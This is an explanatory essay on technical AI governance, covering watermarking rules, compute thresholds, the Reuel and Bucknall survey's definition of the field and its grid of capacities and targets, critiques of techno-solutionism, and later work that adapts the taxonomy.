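# Technical AI governance: how surveys define the field and classify its open problems

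## AI governance and how its technical side came to be surveyed

AI governance consists of the processes and structures through which governments, companies and other bodies make, carry out and enforce decisions about artificial intelligence. It includes laws such as the European Union's AI Act, company policies, industry standards and agreements between states. Technical AI governance is the part of this work that needs engineers and scientists, who provide analysis and tools that help these decisions take effect. The main catalogue of its unsolved problems is *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a survey by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues that first came out in July 2024 and appeared in a journal in April 2025.

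### A rule that ran ahead of its technique

One European rule shows why AI governance has a technical side. Article 50(2) of the AI Act, as the European Commission explains it, requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The aim is that someone who comes across a photograph or a news item should be able to find out whether a machine made it. Legislators can decide who owes this duty and for which content, but whether anyone can carry it out depends on statistics and signal processing.

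The obvious way to comply is a watermark, a hidden pattern in the content. Text is the hardest kind of content to watermark. A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next word (strictly, word fragment) and then drawing one. In a common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two new halves at each step, and the system favours one half too slightly for readers to notice. A detector that holds the key counts the favoured words. In 200 words of human prose there will be about 100, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the chance of finding 140 or more is less than one in ten million.

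Rewording the passage weakens the watermark, because each replacement word falls in the favoured half only half the time, and the count drifts back towards 100. Text from a system without a watermark has no surplus of favoured words. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) found in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that watermarking had advanced a good deal, but that detecting unmarked AI content remained difficult in every medium.

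Policymakers took up watermarking anyway. Bucknall, one of the survey's two lead authors, remembers it as "a massive thing in policymaking circles" when nobody could be sure that a scheme would survive a determined attempt to remove it. About two years later, in the talk *An Overview of Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, 2025), he still said the method had "shaky technical foundations". More basically, he questioned what watermarking text is meant to achieve when anybody can rephrase it.

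The United States and the European Union approached the labelling of synthetic content differently. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 treated the technique as unfinished, and set out to identify existing practices and support the development of standards and techniques, with watermarking as an example. The AI Act imposed a duty, but Article 50 requires robust and reliable solutions only as far as this is technically feasible, so a provider who does what the state of the art allows may well be within the law. As a result, the public can conclude almost nothing from the absence of a mark, although finding one is informative.

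The Council of the EU approved the Act in May 2024, but the European Commission announced a voluntary code with steps for compliance only on 10 June 2026, in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). That was less than two months before the duty began to apply on 2 August. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave generative systems already on the market by 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2).

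### The concepts behind the rules

Other rules run into similar trouble, and understanding them requires a few terms. Developers *train* a model by running a program that processes an enormous amount of data and adjusts billions of numbers, the model's *weights*, until the outputs are what the developer wants. *Inference* is the use of the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks, during which the weights stay fixed. Anyone who copies the file containing the weights can run the model without paying for the training and without the developer's supervision, which is why the 2023 executive order required companies to report who held the weights of certain powerful models and how they protected them.

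*Compute* means the chips and the computation that go into training or running a model. It is usually measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP, and the provider must then notify the Commission. The American order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 300 years to reach the European threshold. With 10,000 such chips, it would take under twelve days to reach the European threshold and about four months to reach the American one.

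To apply a threshold of this kind, someone has to count the computations. Reuel, Soder and colleagues point out that in 2024 no method existed for verifying whether a large model was being trained, so a regulator had to rely on what the developer chose to report. Some engineers had proposed chips that limit or report the number of computations they perform. Even with such chips, a regulator would want to tell training from inference, since the thresholds apply to training. The same paper lists ways of doing this from data about a chip's activity among its open research topics.

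The *trusted execution environment* (TEE), which often comes up in this context, is a protected area of a chip that keeps data private, even from the machine's owner, and can certify which program it ran. Suppose a developer will not show its model's weights to an inspector, who will not share the test questions because the developer might train the model on them. In principle, both could put their secrets inside a TEE, run the test there, and receive only the score and a certificate that the agreed program produced it. Doing this reliably on the specialised chips that run large AI models was still a research problem in 2024.

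How much an outsider can learn also depends on *access*. A tester with *black-box* access can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, as any customer can. *Grey-box* access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities behind each word, and *white-box* access includes all of them, weights included. A writer who wants to know whether a company used her books in training has little chance of finding out from the outputs alone, and methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to particular training data are even weaker without white-box access.

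A *third-party audit* is an examination by a body independent of the developer. It might test whether a model gives dangerous help under pressure, or whether a product meets a standard. Reuel, Soder and colleagues expected enforcement to rely heavily on such bodies but found that few existed. They also found that the scope of an audit and the procedure for certifying auditors were unsettled.

### From a research agenda to a survey

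Researchers had named a technical component of AI governance years before any of these laws. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, aimed to introduce scholars to a field that was receiving what he called "negligible" attention. He asked which norms, policies and institutions would best guide the world through the arrival of advanced AI, and he was concerned with extreme risks such as an arms race between states, entrenched totalitarian rule and systems that do not share human values.

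Dafoe divided the research into three clusters and compared them to parts of building a city. The *technical landscape* is like the facts about materials, such as trends in the price and strength of steel. It covers mapping what future AI systems might do, modelling how progress depends on compute, data and talent, forecasting that progress, and judging how hard it will be to make systems safe. *AI politics* covers the competing motives of firms, governments and publics, and the ways they can end up hurting one another, as developers, residents and businesses can in a city. *Ideal governance*, like a city's master plan, concerns what everyone would build if they could cooperate.

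In this scheme, technical researchers mostly find out what is possible and pass that knowledge on to those who study politics and institutions. One exception turned out to be important. Under the technical landscape, Dafoe asked how far outsiders would be able to observe that an AI system is safe, because agreements with external oversight would depend on it. He put the related matter of third-party verification and enforcement at the end of the politics cluster.

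That question grew into an engineering programme. If two rival states or companies are to hold back from a dangerous training run, each needs a way to catch the other cheating, and neither will accept inspections that expose its commercial or military secrets. By 2022, researchers worried about large-scale AI risk were presenting this as work for people with technical skills. They proposed devices on chips or network switches that would register very large training runs, software for auditing models, and analysis of satellite images to find hidden data centres. The devices would have to be cheap, respect privacy, and either resist tampering or reveal it. Most of this was speculative, but the International Atomic Energy Agency offered an encouraging precedent, since it relies on a broad range of equipment to check that countries keep to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The same researchers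 also counted forecasting, information security and writing technical standards as governance work, so the emphasis had shifted from understanding AI for policymakers to building what their policies would need.

By 2024 there was law to test this against. Reuel, Soder and colleagues examined policy documents from three jurisdictions: the EU's AI Act, two documents from the Biden White House, and Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic media. They asked which techniques each document relied on and whether those techniques existed. Many did not exist or were not yet usable. The AI Act and Biden's executive order both required tests of powerful models for dangerous behaviour, but nobody had yet devised tests for many of the risks in question. The Chinese rules required providers of recommendation services to keep to mainstream values and stop the spread of negative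 information, but no known training method guarantees that a system will follow a given set of values.

The gaps that Reuel, Soder and colleagues list differ in kind. Verifying a training run is an engineering problem that somebody might solve. The European wish for data sets free of harmful bias presupposes an agreed definition of fairness, and the disagreement over that definition is largely about values. More research will clarify the options but won't settle which one to choose. The group accepts this, describing AI governance as full of value-laden decisions and rejecting the notion that technology alone can fix AI's harms. Their review is also a set of examples, so it doesn't show what proportion of AI rules lack a working technique.

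The other half of the paper's case concerns people with technical expertise. In a survey published in 2017, fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States went into government and more than 65% went to private companies, though these proportions may have changed since. The paper uses the Boeing 737 groundings to illustrate what happens when expertise is missing. Engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration did not fully grasp the risks of the flight-control software implicated in the crashes, and the software received a low-risk classification that spared it closer scrutiny. It is not obvious that better tools would have helped. Standards bodies have the expertise but draw most of it from the industry whose obligations they are writing, so the paper urges academic researchers to join them.

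The position paper ended with a promise of a research agenda for the missing techniques. The 2024 survey followed about a month later, and three of the position paper's four authors, Anka Reuel, Lisa Soder and Ben Bucknall, co-wrote it. Reuel, of Stanford University, and Bucknall, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, led the survey as equal contributors. A September 2024 listing of the survey at Oxford has 31 authors, and the record in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* has 33, with David Bau and Paul Bricman added. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, is on both lists.

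The survey's long author list does not necessarily indicate consensus. According to a note on the first page, the paper's scope means that inclusion as an author does not imply endorsement of everything in it, except in the case of Reuel and Bucknall. The other 31 authors may disagree with some of its judgements.

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues wrote for technical researchers and research funders. They explain what technical AI governance is and why it matters, then sort its open problems by what those who govern AI need to be able to do and by the part of AI development concerned. They describe the resulting catalogue as incomplete. The policy institute interface, where Soder works, points readers to an online repository of the open questions and resources for working on them. In a short talk a week before the release, also called *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), Bucknall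 said that he and his co-authors saw the work as one component of AI governance, "strictly in service" of political and other solutions, and were not offering a technical fix for AI's problems.

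## What counts as technical AI governance

The field had no settled name when Reuel and Bucknall began surveying it. They searched Google Scholar and the preprint library SSRN for titles and abstracts that combined the word "technical" with AI and with governance or regulation, and found none. They therefore chose their own definition, "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". Bucknall told an audience in July 2024 that other definitions were possible.

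### The words of the definition

Reuel and Bucknall use *technical* to mean work in the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related fields. They count politics, economics, law and philosophy as non-technical. They classify work by its discipline, so a treaty lawyer's analysis falls outside the definition even if it is as specialised as a cryptographer's. The phrase "related fields" leaves the boundary unclear, since a good deal of modern economics is statistics.

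A *tool* is something people can use, such as software that searches a training set for copyrighted text. *Analysis* produces knowledge, and it counts as technical AI governance even when it shows that something can't be done. For example, Reuel and Bucknall cite a 2023 argument that strong watermarks for generative models are impossible. Legislators benefit from learning that an option is unavailable before they draft a law.

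Governance includes company policies as well as laws, so an engineer who helps a developer enforce its own rules on who may copy model weights is supporting governance.

*Supporting* is the vaguest word. It could mean that the maker intends the work to help those who govern, or that someone later uses it for that purpose. In a footnote, Reuel and Bucknall lean towards the second reading, saying they consider work that makes AI systems safer or more capable only where it supports governance. *Effective* concerns whether a rule achieves its aim, whatever that aim is. Software that helped Chinese officials check that recommendation feeds keep to mainstream values would qualify, as would software that helped European officials find discriminatory hiring systems.

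### Identify, inform, enhance

Reuel and Bucknall describe three ways technical AI governance can contribute, one of which is to identify areas that need governing. For example, someone who follows progress in AI video generation can better predict the risk of deepfakes (fabricated footage of real people) and warn legislators early.

Technical AI governance can *inform* a choice between policies. A government might require safety tests before a product goes on sale, or let companies sell freely and penalise them for harm. The better policy depends partly on how good the tests are. Reuel and Bucknall warn that with tests as weak as today's, a licensing scheme could fail to make products safe and also give the public a false sense of security.

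Technical AI governance can also *enhance* governance options by making rules easier to enforce or obey. For example, robust methods for testing models through black-box access could let outside auditors examine them more thoroughly, even when developers refuse to give access to the internals.

One piece of work may serve all of these purposes at different times. For example, a test might first reveal that chatbots help people make weapons, then show which of two safeguards works better, and later become a check that a law requires.

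Reuel and Bucknall see a useful parallel in finance. In *Leveraging technology to support supervision*, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) uses "regtech" for technology that helps banks and other regulated firms meet their compliance and reporting duties, and "suptech" for technology that serves regulation, supervision and oversight. It describes the two as closely related in many ways. In AI, the software a provider uses to watermark its output resembles regtech, and a detector that an official uses resembles suptech. Technical AI governance includes both, along with tools for people who are neither regulators nor regulated, such as academic auditors. Finance also shows that building a tool does not ensure its use. *Making Suptech Work* (Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2025) looks for the institutional factors that lead financial authorities to adopt suptech, which better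 software alone may not change.

### Hard cases

Designing a protocol for locating AI chips clearly counts as technical AI governance, because it produces a technical tool that officials could use to enforce export restrictions. For example, a chip that answers a server's query within ten milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. Reuel and Bucknall treat verifying chip location as its own problem area.

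Technical AI governance also includes work that doesn't involve building anything, such as extrapolating trends in training compute, which Reuel and Bucknall list among their open problems. Suppose legislators set a threshold at ten times the size of the largest training run so far. If the largest runs triple in size every year, a developer will cross the threshold in about 25 months, and if they double, in about 40. Anyone deciding how often to revise the threshold needs to know which growth rate is more accurate. The same forecast would not count as technical AI governance if a chipmaker bought it to plan production, because it would not support governance.

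An engineer who works out which way of counting training computation best tracks risk is doing technical AI governance, but a lawyer who drafts the legal threshold is not, even if they write the clause together. Drafting rules is part of governing, which the field is supposed to support. The lawyer needs the engineer's help because the counting method can determine which models the rule covers. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP on the main training run and another 3 × 10^24 on generating synthetic training data and on fine-tuning, which is further training for particular purposes. The model is under the European threshold of 10^25 if only the main run counts, but over it if everything does. Reuel and Bucknall treat it as unsettled whether such auxiliary computation belongs in the total. They also point out that a smaller model with targeted training can outperform a larger one, which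 makes compute a doubtful measure of risk.

An economist who measures job losses is harder to place. Her discipline falls outside the definition, and Reuel and Bucknall name labour impacts among the subjects their taxonomy omits. Yet their open problems include estimating a system's economic impact before its release and measuring how different industries use AI. If she compares payrolls at firms that adopted AI with payrolls at firms that did not, her method is applied statistics, and her result could reveal a need for intervention just as a study of deepfakes could. The definition supports both answers because it sorts work by discipline, while disciplines share methods. The most consistent reading includes a researcher who estimates which tasks a system can perform, since that takes technical knowledge of the system. It excludes one who measures what employers then did, though governments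 need that information at least as much.

A company's benchmark, a standard set of test questions with a score, is technical. If the company made it for marketing, whether it counts as technical AI governance depends on what "supporting" means. It doesn't count if the test is intention, but if the test is use, it counts once a regulator or auditor relies on it, even if it is flawed. Reuel and Bucknall give reasons to be wary of benchmarks in general. Developers often use them to guide their work, which biases the scores, and a model that answers exam questions well may not have the understanding that the score is supposed to measure. Research into whether the company's benchmark measures what the company advertises would count even before a regulator or auditor relied on the benchmark.

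### The boundary with policy and sociotechnical research

Reuel and Bucknall separate technical AI governance from policy even within a single task. Authors may have a right to keep their work out of training data, and a company that respects that right needs both a procedure for handling their requests and a way to find the works in its data. The survey covers how to find the works but not the procedure, because Reuel and Bucknall regard organisational processes as mostly non-technical.

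Technical AI governance is harder to separate from *sociotechnical* research. *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (Chen and Metcalf, 2024), an explainer from the research institute Data & Society, defines this approach as viewing society and technology together as one system. It traces the term to a British coal mine after the Second World War. The owner had brought in large machines that should have raised output per worker, but discontent and slowdowns cancelled the gains. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute interviewed the miners and learned that they had previously worked in small, stable teams, were paid by the weight of their coal and took pride in outdoing one another. The new machines needed many workers at once, and the owner now measured their output in aggregate. The teams lost their purpose, a problem that inspecting the machinery alone would not have revealed.

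Suppose a regulator acquires software that flags discriminatory hiring systems. A technical researcher would measure how often it is right. A sociotechnical researcher would also ask whether inspectors trust it, who has to act on a warning, and what employers do to avoid one. Chen and Metcalf regard these sociotechnical questions as a complement to technical analysis, which is still needed to find out whether the code works and meets the regulator's specifications.

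Reuel and Bucknall quote Chen and Metcalf's definition and compare their own field with it. They say that technical AI governance considers how technical work can help carry out governance, and that the two approaches can complement each other. This distinction is more convincing for the questions each approach asks than for the subjects each studies, because Reuel and Bucknall's own open problems include predicting an AI system's effects on society, which they describe as a large-scale sociotechnical problem.

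Some sociotechnical researchers would reject the boundary. *How to Think Like a Sociotechnical Researcher*, by a senior researcher at Data & Society, starts from the assumption that no system is purely technical. Chen and Metcalf agree that even a system in a laboratory is sociotechnical, but they think the difference between questions before and after deployment still matters for regulation. Their milder view is easier to reconcile with the survey, and it places most of the overlap at deployment, when the public encounters the systems.

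### The charge of techno-solutionism

Many sociotechnical researchers also object on political grounds to *techno-solutionism*, which Reuel and Bucknall define as relying solely on technical fixes for complex and often normative social problems. Reuel and Bucknall acknowledge that it can escape democratic oversight and create new problems that need fixing.

Critics of solutionism often target the belief that AI can cure society's ills. *Beyond AI Solutionism*, a talk at Umeå University, set out to challenge the idea that correctly built AI can solve problems from unfair credit checks to racism. Tools for governing AI are meant to do less, but the same objection applies when legislators write technical fixes into law. Critics of the US Kids Online Safety Act object that its "duty of care" presumes companies could remedy bullying and mental distress by designing better products. In *Nerd Harder*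 (2025), researchers at the UNC Center for Media Law and Policy found three related mistakes in recent American state laws on children's online safety: reducing safety to a checklist of features, assuming that verifying users' ages would prevent harm, and overestimating how far design can shape social outcomes.

These laws ask engineers to repair a social harm. Most tools in the survey have a narrower purpose, such as confirming where a chip is or what data went into a model, so the objection applies less to them. It is strongest where engineers have to turn a contested value into a number, as they do with fairness. According to *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), work on algorithmic fairness often centres on narrow mathematical definitions and leaves in place the social conditions that produce much of the harm.

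Even the mathematical work requires a political choice. Suppose software flags loan applicants who will probably default. In group A, 50 of 100 applicants would default, and in group B, 20 of 100. In both groups the software catches 80% of the future defaulters, and 80% of the people it flags would default. It flags 50 people in group A, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 in group B, 4 of them wrongly. So a reliable applicant has a 20% chance of a wrongful flag in group A (10 of 50) and a 5% chance in group B (4 of 80). As long as the software wrongly flags anyone, an engineer can equalise those chances only by making one of the two 80% rates differ between the groups.

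If an engineer or a standards committee picks the measure, the public may never learn that there was a choice. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) gave an early warning that framing ethical problems as design flaws shields them from democratic intervention. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, distinguish two shortfalls in existing regulation. The technical deficit is that legislatures struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly. The democratic deficit is that when legislatures rely on industry for the standards, private bodies make value-laden decisions that belong to accountable public ones. Technical AI governance responds directly to the technical deficit. It may widen the democratic one, depending on who does the work and who employs them, which the definition does not specify.

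Another criticism is that technical governance works at the wrong scale. *The Last Vote* (2025) argues that AI redistributes political power and so affects democratic institutions themselves, and that purely technical approaches fail to address this. Its proposed remedy, however, includes a formal taxonomy of risks and metrics for assessing democratic impact, which is fairly close to what Reuel and Bucknall call assessment. The criticism therefore seems to concern what people measure more than whether technical tools can help.

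Reuel and Bucknall see their tools as serving wider solutions. They reply that solving every problem in their catalogue would not solve AI governance, and that some matters, such as giving affected countries a say in international decisions, may depend mostly on non-technical measures. Other technical writers take the same position. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, treats technical tools as a support for legal and ethical governance, not a replacement for it. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) covers ways to make every action of an AI system, from a database entry to a message, pass through a checkpoint. It treats accountability, legitimacy and democratic participation as essential but outside its scope.

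The reply answers the charge that the field thinks tools are enough, but it does less to answer the worry about limited attention and money. In a policy brief attached to the survey, Reuel and Bucknall ask governments to fund technical AI governance and research it in-house, and they want international summits to focus on it. Oduro and Kneese (2024), in *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, urge governments to draw on the humanities and social sciences because technical assessments alone are insufficient. A ministry could do both, but expertise from the humanities and social sciences may have a harder route into government. Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025), in *Troubling translation*, conclude from two case studies that sociotechnical findings enter AI policy through lasting relationships, and that "translating" research for officials is not enough.

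### Can a catalogue of tools be neutral?

Reuel and Bucknall also claim to take no normative position on whether the governance proposals behind their open problems are desirable or effective, but they do not quite keep to this on effectiveness. They doubt pre-market tests and compute thresholds, and describe compute controls as a blunt instrument. They also suggest that earlier American export rules had loopholes, because Nvidia's A800 chip complied with the rules and could still perform complex AI tasks. These judgements are conditional on a policy's goal, though. Even an opponent of export controls can agree that a rule that lets the A800 through is a poor way to keep powerful chips out of China.

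The choice of problems is a less obvious source of bias. Reuel and Bucknall looked for gaps by comparing existing regulatory aims with what technology could do, so their method favored the priorities of people who already write rules. They partly corrected for this by checking their categories against academic lists of AI's harms, including one by Shelby and colleagues that drew on 172 papers. But they kept only challenges with a technical component, so a harm that no tool addresses will barely appear in such a catalogue, however serious it is.

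Neutrality is hardest to maintain where the tools can do harm. Hardware that monitors advanced chips could show authorities what companies are training in private, but a government could also use it to monitor individuals who use such chips legitimately. Software that removes illegal images from a public dataset, so that nobody can find them by comparing versions, could also help a developer hide what it did with its data. Broad access to a system may conflict with keeping it secure. Reuel and Bucknall acknowledge these problems and call for careful management, but still argue that progress on the open problems can make governance more robust "on net". They do not show how they weighed the benefits against the dangers. The catalogue has ten problem areas under security and five under access. The number of areas is a poor measure of importance, but a funder who divided money evenly among them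 would spend twice as much on security as on access.

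## Capacities and targets, the two axes of the 2024 survey

Problem areas are the smallest units in Reuel and Bucknall's classification. Each one falls under a *capacity*, which is something that people who govern AI need to be able to do. Most also fall under a *target*, the part of AI development or use that the capacity concerns. Capacities and targets form the two axes of a grid.

### What the grid holds

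There are six capacities. Assessment means evaluating AI systems and their effects. Access means letting outsiders use systems, data or other resources with an acceptable loss of privacy and security. Verification is checking whether a claim about a system is true, and security is protecting the system's components from unauthorized access, use or tampering. Operationalization turns laws and principles into technical procedures and standards. Ecosystem monitoring tracks how the development, use and effects of AI change over time.

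The four targets are data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment, which covers the release of a system and what people then do with it. Assessment, access, verification and security each apply to every target, which gives sixteen combinations. Verifying a chip's location, for example, falls under verification of compute, and protecting a model's weights from theft falls under security of models and algorithms. Operationalization and ecosystem monitoring cut across the targets, since a legal requirement or an industry trend seldom involves only one of them.

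Readers can use the grid as an index, by column or by row. An engineer who knows chips can look down the compute column for work on locating chips, identifying what they are computing and making them hard to tamper with. An official who has to check companies' claims can look along the verification row for work on training data, chips, models and audits.

The totals below come from counting the headings and example questions in the April 2025 version of the survey. The survey does not report these totals itself. The four target columns show the number of problem areas, except in the bottom row.

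| Capacity | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment | Problem areas | Example questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 29 |
| Access | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| Verification | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 24 |
| Security | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 23 |
| Operationalization | – | – | – | – | 2 | 3 |
| Ecosystem monitoring | – | – | – | – | 4 | 7 |
| All problem areas | 7 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 38 | |
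| All example questions | 23 | 23 | 23 | 22 | | 101 |

Security has the most problem areas, but assessment has the most questions, so which capacity got the most money would depend on whether a funder divided it by area or by question.

The bottom row shows 22 or 23 example questions for each target, even though the problem areas are spread unevenly, with ten for models and seven for data. It would be surprising if chips and data sets happened to have the same number of unsolved problems. The even spread probably comes from trying to cover each of the four targets at similar length. If so, it gives no information about where the difficulties lie.

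The cell for access and compute may show the same pressure. Its one problem area is the gap in compute between companies that own large numbers of chips and academics who cannot afford them. Elsewhere in the access row, outsiders want to examine something a developer controls, such as its data, model or usage records, whereas these academics want chips of their own. Both can reasonably be called access, but they need different remedies, since a method for sharing data privately does not help a laboratory without hardware.

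### One ban, six capacities

Suppose a legislature forbids developers to train models on works they have no licence to use. All six capacities include problems relevant to this ban, so it can illustrate what each capacity contributes.

The work begins with operationalization, although the survey covers it fifth. Somebody has to turn "unlicensed" into a test that software or an inspector can apply. A web page may carry no licence notice, and a novel may carry a free licence from a fan who had no right to grant one. Since nobody can read billions of pages, officials will probably also need a tolerance, such as one unlicensed document in 10,000.

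Assessment then requires finding the documents. A developer might have a collection of one billion, of which 20 million are unlicensed. If its software catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it flags 67 million documents, of which only 18 million, or 27%, are unlicensed. If the developer deletes everything flagged, it loses 49 million documents that it was entitled to use, and 2 million unlicensed ones remain among the other 933 million, a share about 21 times the tolerance.

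An outside inspector can discover this only with access to the data, but she doesn't need much. A random sample of 3,000 documents from the cleaned collection would contain about six unlicensed ones, and the chance of its containing none is under 0.2%. Clearing an honest developer takes a larger sample: to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000, she has to draw about 30,000 documents and find no unlicensed ones. The collection may contain personal information or trade secrets, which is why Reuel and Bucknall include ways of giving third parties access to data while preserving privacy.

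The inspector now knows what is in the file the developer showed her. Whether the developer trained its model on that file and nothing else is a question of verification. Evidence from other targets may help. If chip records showed twice as much computation as the declared file would need, she would have reason to ask what the rest was for. The developer might have an innocent explanation, such as training on the same data twice.

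If the developer did break the ban, deleting the documents won't undo their effect on the model, because training has already adjusted its weights. The developer could scrap the model and train another, at great expense. Reuel and Bucknall list a possible alternative, *machine unlearning*, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a finished model. They group it with *model disgorgement*, which removes the effects of data the developer should not have used.

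They file both under the security of models, which is an awkward fit. Security protects components from people without authorization, but here the wrongdoer is the developer, and no one has stolen or tampered with the model. The classification makes sense if the component is the unlicensed novel and the unauthorized use is training on it. But then the data needs protection, and the remedy would fit equally well in the data column.

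Ecosystem monitoring covers the industry, not just one developer. Several companies may have taken the same novels from the same public archive. If officials knew who supplied data to whom, they could deal with the archive once instead of pursuing each company in turn. Over several years, monitoring could also show whether developers had begun to buy licences or had moved their training to countries without a ban.

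The example shows two things that the grid does not. First, some capacities depend on others. The inspector needed access to verify the developer's claim, and the access was useful only because someone had worked out how to recognise an unlicensed document. A funder relying on the grid might therefore pay for excellent detection software that no inspector has the access to run. Second, a capacity with few open questions can still be important. Operationalization has only three of the 101 questions, but it decided how many documents the inspector had to read.

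A single rule can also involve several targets. This ban is about data, but some of the evidence came from compute, and the remedy applied to the model. A researcher interested in copyright who read only the data column would miss unlearning.

### How the authors built and checked the categories

Reuel and Bucknall, the two lead authors, had no existing scheme to adopt because their first literature search had found nothing under the name of technical AI governance. They took a draft to a focus group of five experts, whose feedback led them to add the second axis. They held further rounds with more than 30 people and also compared their categories with earlier taxonomies, including lists of AI's harms.

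A group of five can improve a draft but is too small to show that it is free of flaws. If one specialist in five would spot a particular flaw, five specialists picked at random would all miss it about a third of the time, and 30 would all miss it roughly once in 800 times. These figures assume that the specialists judge independently, but experts who read the same papers and go to the same workshops tend to overlook the same things. People who helped to shape a classification are also poorly placed to test it.

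Reuel and Bucknall say their capacities are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, so a problem may belong to several capacities or to none. But they also report checking the categories for distinctness and exhaustiveness. The two statements are compatible if the aim was to reduce overlaps and gaps as far as was practical. The first is still safer to rely on because it claims less. A problem's absence from the grid does not mean that nobody needs to solve it, since some subjects, such as organizational processes, have no column.

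Some of the survey's categories overlap. It has one problem area on classifying what chips are computing, under assessment, and another on verifying what they are computing, under verification. An engineer might use the same measurements of chip activity for both. The difference is whether someone has made a claim about the computation. A regulator who wants to know whether a data centre is training a model is doing assessment. If the owner has assured her that it is not, checking that assurance is verification. The distinction matters to a lawyer, because a false assurance may be an offence, but it matters less to the engineer, who may read the same literature and solve much the same problem in either case.

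Reuel and Bucknall admit that they have no independently established right answer to compare their classification with. No one has a complete list of the field's open problems, and different classifications can serve different purposes equally well. Some classifications may still be more useful than others, and their usefulness can be measured.

A simple experiment could test whether the capacities are distinct. Two researchers would get the definitions and the same 100 problems, and each would independently assign every problem to a capacity. Suppose they agreed on 70. If both used the capacities in the same proportions as the survey's example questions, they would agree on about 22 by chance, so they would have achieved 48 of the remaining 78 possible agreements, or about 62%. Their disagreements would show which boundaries confuse people, probably including the one between assessment and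 verification. The validation that Reuel and Bucknall describe relied on discussion, which can settle what a category should mean but doesn't show that people outside the discussion would apply it the same way.

Exhaustiveness is harder to test, but a second, independently compiled list of open problems would help. If 40 of the 50 problems on that list were already in the survey, a reasonable guess would be that the survey covers about 80% of the field. That guess would be too high if both lists missed the same problems.

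The journal version kept the six capacities and four targets of the July 2024 version. This only weakly supports the categories, because reviewers can ask whether a definition is clear or a problem is missing but, like the authors, have no ground truth to check the categories against.

### What later researchers have done with it

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, 2026) lists 16 technical challenges in one part of the field, making *open-weight* models safe. These are models whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download. The challenges are grouped under training data, training algorithms, evaluations, deployment and ecosystem monitoring. Evaluations and ecosystem monitoring correspond to capacities in the 2024 survey's grid, and the other three resemble targets, so this list combines the survey's two axes.

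A list with one set of headings is probably the better choice for 16 problems, since a grid of sixteen cells would average one problem per cell. But some problems are harder to place in the list. A test of whether a downloaded model still refuses dangerous requests could go under either evaluations or deployment, whereas the grid would place it under both. Casper co-authored the survey, so the list is not an independent check on the survey's coverage.

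Other researchers have adopted the capacities more directly. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) applies them to AI systems that help governments negotiate, impose sanctions or respond to a crisis. Pozniak and Sania, of Harvard's Belfer Center, wrote the paper for the second ICML workshop on technical AI governance research. They describe the survey's scheme as deliberately general about the domain of use. Its deployment column treats a chatbot that suggests recipes and one that advises on sanctions as the same target, and their paper adds the missing attention to domain.

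They argue that foreign policy is a hard place to evaluate anything. Unlike players of a board game, who have a fixed set of moves, diplomats can invent a proposal or dissolve the institution that enforces the rules. Governments deliberately hide and misrepresent their intentions, so nobody knows for certain what the right reading of a situation was. They also want several things at once, such as security, legitimacy and survival at home, so deciding what counts as success is partly political.

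Pozniak and Sania then discuss each capacity without dividing it by target. Assessment lacks practitioners to validate the answers and tests that resemble real diplomacy. For access, they suggest that developers publish redacted descriptions of their systems and that testers use synthetic scenarios to avoid revealing classified material. Under operationalization, they warn that hierarchy and confidentiality can distort how officials use test results. Secrecy also hampers ecosystem monitoring, because outsiders can't tell whether allied ministries all depend on the same few models and might therefore make the same mistake at the same time.

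Their treatment of verification shows how the categories shift in use. They point out that a diplomatic decision may take years to play out and that no one can trace the outcome to a single choice, so they recommend examining the system's intermediate steps instead of the results. This is sensible advice, but in the survey's terms most of it is assessment, since it concerns how good the system's reasoning is. Verification would mean confirming a claim, such as that the ministry is running the version of the model that the testers approved. That problem is narrower and possibly more tractable, and it is easily overlooked when "verification" covers both.

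Pozniak and Sania also rank the capacities, which are unranked in the grid. In their view, all other governance mechanisms depend on assessment and access. The licensing example partly supports this, because the inspector needed both before she could verify anything. But she first needed a definition of "unlicensed", which came from operationalization.

To see where existing research falls, the two authors screened the titles, and in most cases the abstracts, of 79,954 works from 2018 to April 2026. They matched keywords, examined the 1,370 strongest candidates and found 12 papers that evaluate AI on foreign-policy tasks or close substitutes for them. Nearly all the work was on assessment. They also checked 500 records that the keywords had excluded and found none that should have been included.

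That check found no missed papers in a random sample of 500 excluded records, but at 95% confidence this is compatible with a miss rate of up to 0.6%, or about 470 of the roughly 78,600 excluded records. The true number is probably far smaller because the keyword search was deliberately broad, but with a total of only 12, even a few dozen missed papers would change the result. Screening by title and abstract also overlooks any paper that tests a model on a diplomatic task among many others and mentions that task only in the body.

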